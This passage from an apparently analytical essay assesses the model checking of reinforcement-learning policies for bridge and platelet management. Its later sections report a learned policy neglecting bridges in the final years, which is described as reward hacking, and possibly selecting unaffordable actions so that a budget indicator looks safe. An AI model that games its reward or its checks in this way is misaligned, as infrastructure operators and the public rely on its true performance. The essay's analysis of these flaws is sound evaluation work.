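where $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action. A program called a model checker solves these equations for all states. The bridge chain has 27,856 states and about 227,000 transitions, while the full decision problem has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions. Building and checking the chain took 51 seconds.

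Simulation would give a less precise answer. With 1,000 simulated runs, an estimated failure probability of 3.5% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, and an event with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in any of them.

| Event within 20 years | Learned policy | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% | 0% |
| A bridge reaches critical condition (2 or lower) | 11.9% | 0% |
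| A bridge reaches poor condition | 36.2% | 0% |
| The budget reaches zero | 0.0001% | 0% |

The policy does not seem to intervene reliably even when a bridge becomes critical, which is worse than the tolerance for moderate deterioration that Gross infers from the figure for poor condition. A bridge loses at most one point a year, so it must become critical before it fails. Of the networks with a critical bridge, 30% go on to have a failure (3.55 / 11.9). That share would be much lower if the policy reliably intervened when a bridge became critical, particularly since some policy can keep all three bridges out of poor condition for 20 years within the same budget.

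The zeros in the last column are the lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve, regardless of its reward. The learned policy therefore isn't the safest one, but PPO may still have maximised its reward. A policy with the highest possible reward might also let some bridges fail, especially in year 20, when a failure doesn't reduce the reward. To find how much of the 3.55% is due to the reward and how much to PPO, one would compute the optimal policy for the reward, as Golla and colleagues did for edge computing, and check its failure probability. The bridge problem is small enough for this.

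The same question arises in a second *COOL-MC* study, on a blood bank's stock of platelets, which last only a few days. Its cost formula weights a shortage five times as heavily as a discarded unit. The learned policy has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps, compared with about 3 in 10 billion for the best policy. If that best policy minimises stockouts alone, it can discard far more platelets than the cost formula would justify, so part of the gap may again come from the two policies having different goals.

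The platelet study also shows that the method can check sequences of events, which an average cost per day would not reveal. In about half of the stockouts, the stock goes from at least five units to none in one jump, so a manager watching for low stock would get no warning.

### A false year

To find out whether the policy neglects bridges near the end, Gross changed one of its inputs. The bridges aged as usual, but the policy always received a year between 16 and 19, as if the last budget cycle had begun. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.54%.

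A false input can also disrupt a policy network for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Gross adds that the other budget cycles gave the same result as the baseline. If this means that feeding the policy years from earlier cycles in the same way did no harm, the late years themselves cause the neglect. Gross classes the behaviour as reward hacking. The reward encourages it, and a better learner would probably do it more thoroughly.

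The policy normally receives a late year as input only in the last four years, so the rise to 7.54% doesn't measure the damage done in normal use. A bridge in fair condition rarely fails within four years of neglect, so most of the harm would come after year 20, which neither the reward nor the model checker covers. The bridges' ratings at the end of year 20 would measure this harm directly, as would the number of failures if the model ran for another ten years under a sensible rule.

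*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes two reasons for ending an episode. If the task really ends at a fixed time, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit only divides training into episodes of a convenient length, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends treating the last step as an interruption. The learner then uses

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

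as its estimate of the value of that step, instead of $r$ alone, where $V(s')$ is its estimate of what the state it has reached is worth. Bridges still carry traffic after year 20, so the second case applies. With this change, leaving a bridge at rating 1 in the final year would lower the estimated value, and the agent would no longer need the year as an input.

### Which inputs affect the policy

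Gross also measured input sensitivity, often called saliency, which is how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in one input. Averaged over all reachable states, the sensitivity is 2.1 for the rating of bridge 1, 1.3 for bridge 2 and 0.9 for bridge 3. The next table covers states in which one bridge is rated 3 or lower and the other two are rated 5 or higher.

| Worst bridge | Sensitivity to its own rating | Sensitivity to bridge 1's rating | Most influential input |
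|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | 2.74 | 2.74 | Bridge 1's rating |
| Bridge 2 | 1.11 | 1.43 | Bridge 1's rating |
| Bridge 3 | 1.23 | 1.62 | Year within the budget cycle (4.03) |

The policy responds more to bridge 1 even when another bridge is in the worst condition. Gross calls this a structural bias and suggests a network design that treats all bridges alike. The study covers only one agent, trained with one random seed. The bias would be an accident of training if agents with other seeds favoured other bridges, but it would more likely come from the model if they all favoured bridge 1.

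The policy may still maintain bridge 3 adequately despite its low sensitivity to that bridge's rating. Its most common combination of actions is minor maintenance for bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance for bridge 3. If major maintenance is the default for bridge 3, the choice of action needs to depend less on the bridge's rating. Three more queries would give a separate failure probability for each bridge and show whether bridge 3 is at greater risk.

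The averages also count every reachable state equally, however unlikely it is. Most of the 22,394 states in the sensitivity average must follow a poor rating, because the chain for the poor-condition query, which apparently stops growing once a bridge becomes poor, has only 5,174 states. Yet 64% of runs never include a poor rating. The ranking of the inputs depends on their units as well. The planning year is the most influential input overall (2.5) and the year within the budget cycle comes second (2.4), but one step is a third of the budget cycle's range and only a twentieth of the planning year's. If the sensitivities are per unit, multiplying each by its input's range moves the year within the budget cycle from second place to sixth out of seven.

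*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes how Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested popular explanations of game-playing agents in 2020 by altering the scene, for example by mirroring the wall of bricks in Breakout. The explanations often failed, and the researchers concluded that sensitivity maps are useful for exploring a policy but not for explaining it.

Gross's test with coarser ratings comes closer to such an experiment, because it changes an input and measures the consequences. The policy received a rating of 2 for bridge 1 when the actual rating was 0 to 3, 5 when it was 4 to 6, and 7 when it was 7 to 9. The failure probability barely changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%. The rating for bridge 1 therefore doesn't need to be precise, even though it has the largest sensitivity of the three.

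Gross suggests that the whole ten-point scale could shrink to three or five levels. The evidence for this is weak, since only bridge 1 received coarser ratings and the test measured only failure. It would not show whether a bridge spent longer in poor condition or cost more to maintain. Inputs can matter much more. In the platelet study, the stockout probability rose more than elevenfold when Gross removed the count of the freshest platelets from the policy's input.

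The agent also sees every rating without error, while real inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. The coarsening test doesn't cover such errors. Rounding a 4 to a 5 is harmless if the policy treats both ratings alike, but an inspector who records a 4 as a 7 rates a poor bridge as good.

### Swapping one action for another

Another test replaces one action with another wherever the policy selects it and recalculates the probabilities without retraining. When Gross replaced every bridge replacement with major maintenance, the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. Gross concludes that replacement is dispensable, but the swap would also change nothing if this policy rarely replaces a bridge, and the three combinations it selects most often contain no replacements. A policy that replaced bridges at the right time might have avoided some failures.

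The second swap replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, which costs twice as much. The probability of an empty budget rose from 1.2 to 22 in a million. Gross infers that the policy's careful spending depends on the cheaper option. The increase is consistent with that, but 22 in a million is still very low after such a large rise in cost, so it is unclear what an empty budget measures.

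### Is the spending conservative?

Gross describes the policy's spending as conservative because the budget almost never reaches zero. Two details of the model weaken this conclusion. The indicator counts only a balance of exactly zero. Also, if the policy selects a combination that costs more than the remaining budget, the simulator instead carries out the first available one in alphabetical order. By the study's numbering, that would be the combination that does nothing on any bridge.

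The combination that the policy selects most often costs 4. If the policy selected it every year, a budget of 10 would fall to 6 and then to 2. In the third year the simulator would replace the combination with doing nothing, and the balance would stay at 2 until the next refill. The budget would never be empty, even though the policy would select 16 units of work in four years and the bridges would get work in only about two of them.

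Gross varied the budget from 9 to 11 to test the policy's spending, and the probability of an empty budget stayed below 2.1 in a million. The next table shows why testing only this range can't distinguish careful spending from overspending by a policy that always selects a cost of 4.

| Budget | Balance after years 1, 2 and 3 | Reaches zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 9 | 5, 1, 1 | No |
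| 10 | 6, 2, 2 | No |
| 11 | 7, 3, 3 | No |
| 12 | 8, 4, 0 | Yes |

The second swap has the same problem. It raises the cost of the most common combination from 4 to 6, so a policy that selected it every year would go from 10 to 4 and stop there.

The real policy's choices vary from year to year, but they give some support to this reading. Gross labelled each state with the policy's choice and found no state in which it chose to do nothing on all three bridges, so every year's choice costs at least 1. If two of the four choices between refills cost 4 each, the four together cost at least $4+4+1+1 = 10$. The policy must then either empty the budget, which almost never happens, or select something it can't afford. The three most common combinations cost 4, 6 and 4, and they account for 47% of the states. However, this percentage doesn't measure how often the policy selects them over time, so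 two of these choices may rarely fall in the same four years.

The paper doesn't settle the matter. It defines the labels as the actions that the policy selects, so they don't show how often the simulator replaced those actions. If the labels instead recorded the actions carried out, the absence of "do nothing" would mean that the simulator never replaced an action and that the policy stayed within its budget. A query for the probability that the policy ever selects a combination costing more than the remaining budget would show which reading is correct.

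An agent could easily learn to overspend in this way. If the reward is reduced only for work carried out, the agent loses nothing by selecting an unaffordable combination, and it receives the full reward of 1 for the year as long as no bridge fails. *MC PIA*, a set of instructions for an older version of the tool, recommends making every action available in every state, because an agent may otherwise choose an unavailable one and receive a penalty. The bridge paper mentions the replacement rule but no penalty.

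Engineers who verify computer chips call a related problem vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example of a rule requiring every request to eventually receive an acknowledgement. A system that never produces a request satisfies this rule, but passing the check doesn't show how the system handles requests. The paper quotes an observation by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for them. A low value of the budget indicator is similarly uninformative if a policy can overspend without ever reaching it, although the indicator isn't strictly vacuous, since a budget can reach zero.

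### Policies that people can read

Instead of testing a neural network, one can train a policy simple enough to read, usually a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to choose an action. *SPOT* (2025) argues for this approach in safety-critical work because explanations added after training can be incomplete or misleading. Good trees are hard to find, however, because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth.

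In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) trained such a policy for steel girder bridges. Inspectors record what share of a bridge's girder length is in each of four condition states, from best ($s_1$) to worst ($s_4$). Each year the agent chooses nothing, maintenance, repair, rehabilitation or replacement, at costs of 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 2,000. The yearly cost also includes the expected cost of failure, which is about 1 for a bridge entirely in the best state and 621 for one entirely in the worst. Unlike the reward for the three bridges, this one penalizes poor condition every year.

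It also avoids the problem of the final years. The plan covers 200 years with a 3% annual discount, so a cost in the last year counts for only 0.3% of its original value. The policy doesn't receive the year as an input.

Ordinary learning algorithms improve a policy through many small adjustments, but the answer to a yes-or-no question can't change by a small amount. Moayyedi and Yang therefore begin with soft questions. A weighted sum $z$ of the condition shares leads down one branch with probability

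$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

and down the other branch otherwise. At $T = 1$, a sum of 0.05 gives a probability of 51%, while at $T = 0.01$ it gives 99%. Training lowers $T$ gradually from 1 to 0.01, after which rounding the probabilities to yes or no changes little. In a separate classification test, rounding cut accuracy from 90% to 83% when $T$ had stayed at 1, but by only 0.05 percentage points when it had fallen to 0.01.

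After training, a program removes questions that have almost no effect or that no bridge can reach. A single question remained:

$$\text{repair if } 5.72\,s_1 - 0.663\,s_2 - 3.88 \le 0, \quad\text{otherwise maintain.}$$

Dividing by 5.72 simplifies the rule to repairing when less than about 68% to 71% of the girder length is in the best state, where the exact threshold depends on $s_2$.

The rule's average life-cycle cost over 1,000 simulated runs was 1,594, compared with 1,541 for a neural network. The readable rule's cost was therefore about 3.5% higher, but chance could explain the gap of 54, which has a standard error of about 31 if the two policies had different random starting conditions. In a new set of runs, the rule's cost was 1,591, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for readable rules produced by two conventional methods.

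A reader can see without any software that this rule fails to distinguish between the two worst states, although the expected cost of failure is almost five times as high in the worst one. If 75% of the girder length is in the best state and 25% in the worst, the rule calls only for maintenance, which in this model never improves a girder in the worst state. The expected cost of failure for such a bridge is about 156 a year.

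Moayyedi and Yang show how an agency could add its own rule, such as rehabilitating whenever more than 10% is in the worst state. Adding this rule reduced the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561. The difference is small, but in the direction that the gap in the original rule would suggest. A neural network would be harder to correct this way, because nobody could see from its weights what was missing.

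People can misdescribe even a readable rule. Moayyedi and Yang write that maintenance may be enough when the best state is more common than the second-best. But by their formula, a bridge with 60% in the best state and 40% in the second-best needs repair.

A readable policy can also come with an exact check. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model and the largest loss of performance the user will accept. It computes a near-optimal policy, compresses it into a small tree, and uses the same model checker as COOL-MC to confirm that the tree stays within that loss. In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. An exact tree for the best policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out situations that never arise and similar details reduces it to 21 with no loss of performance.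 If the user accepts a loss of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of success, five nodes are enough, and the policy is to go up to the edge, then right, then down.

These trees also have a fallback, which picks an available action at random if the tree recommends one that isn't available. The performance guarantee covers these random choices, but someone reading only the tree wouldn't know how often they occur. The 3.55% failure probability in the bridge study likewise reflects whatever the simulator did in place of unaffordable work.

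As with the edge networks, size limits both kinds of exact check, since each additional bridge multiplies the number of rating combinations by ten and the number of joint actions by four. Gross suggests testing policies from larger problems in a small model that keeps the essential structure, since flaws such as neglect near the end may carry over. This could expose a flaw but can't give a failure probability for the full network. For the 96 components in Virginia, an operator would have to rely on simulation, where events as rare as one in a million are unlikely to appear.
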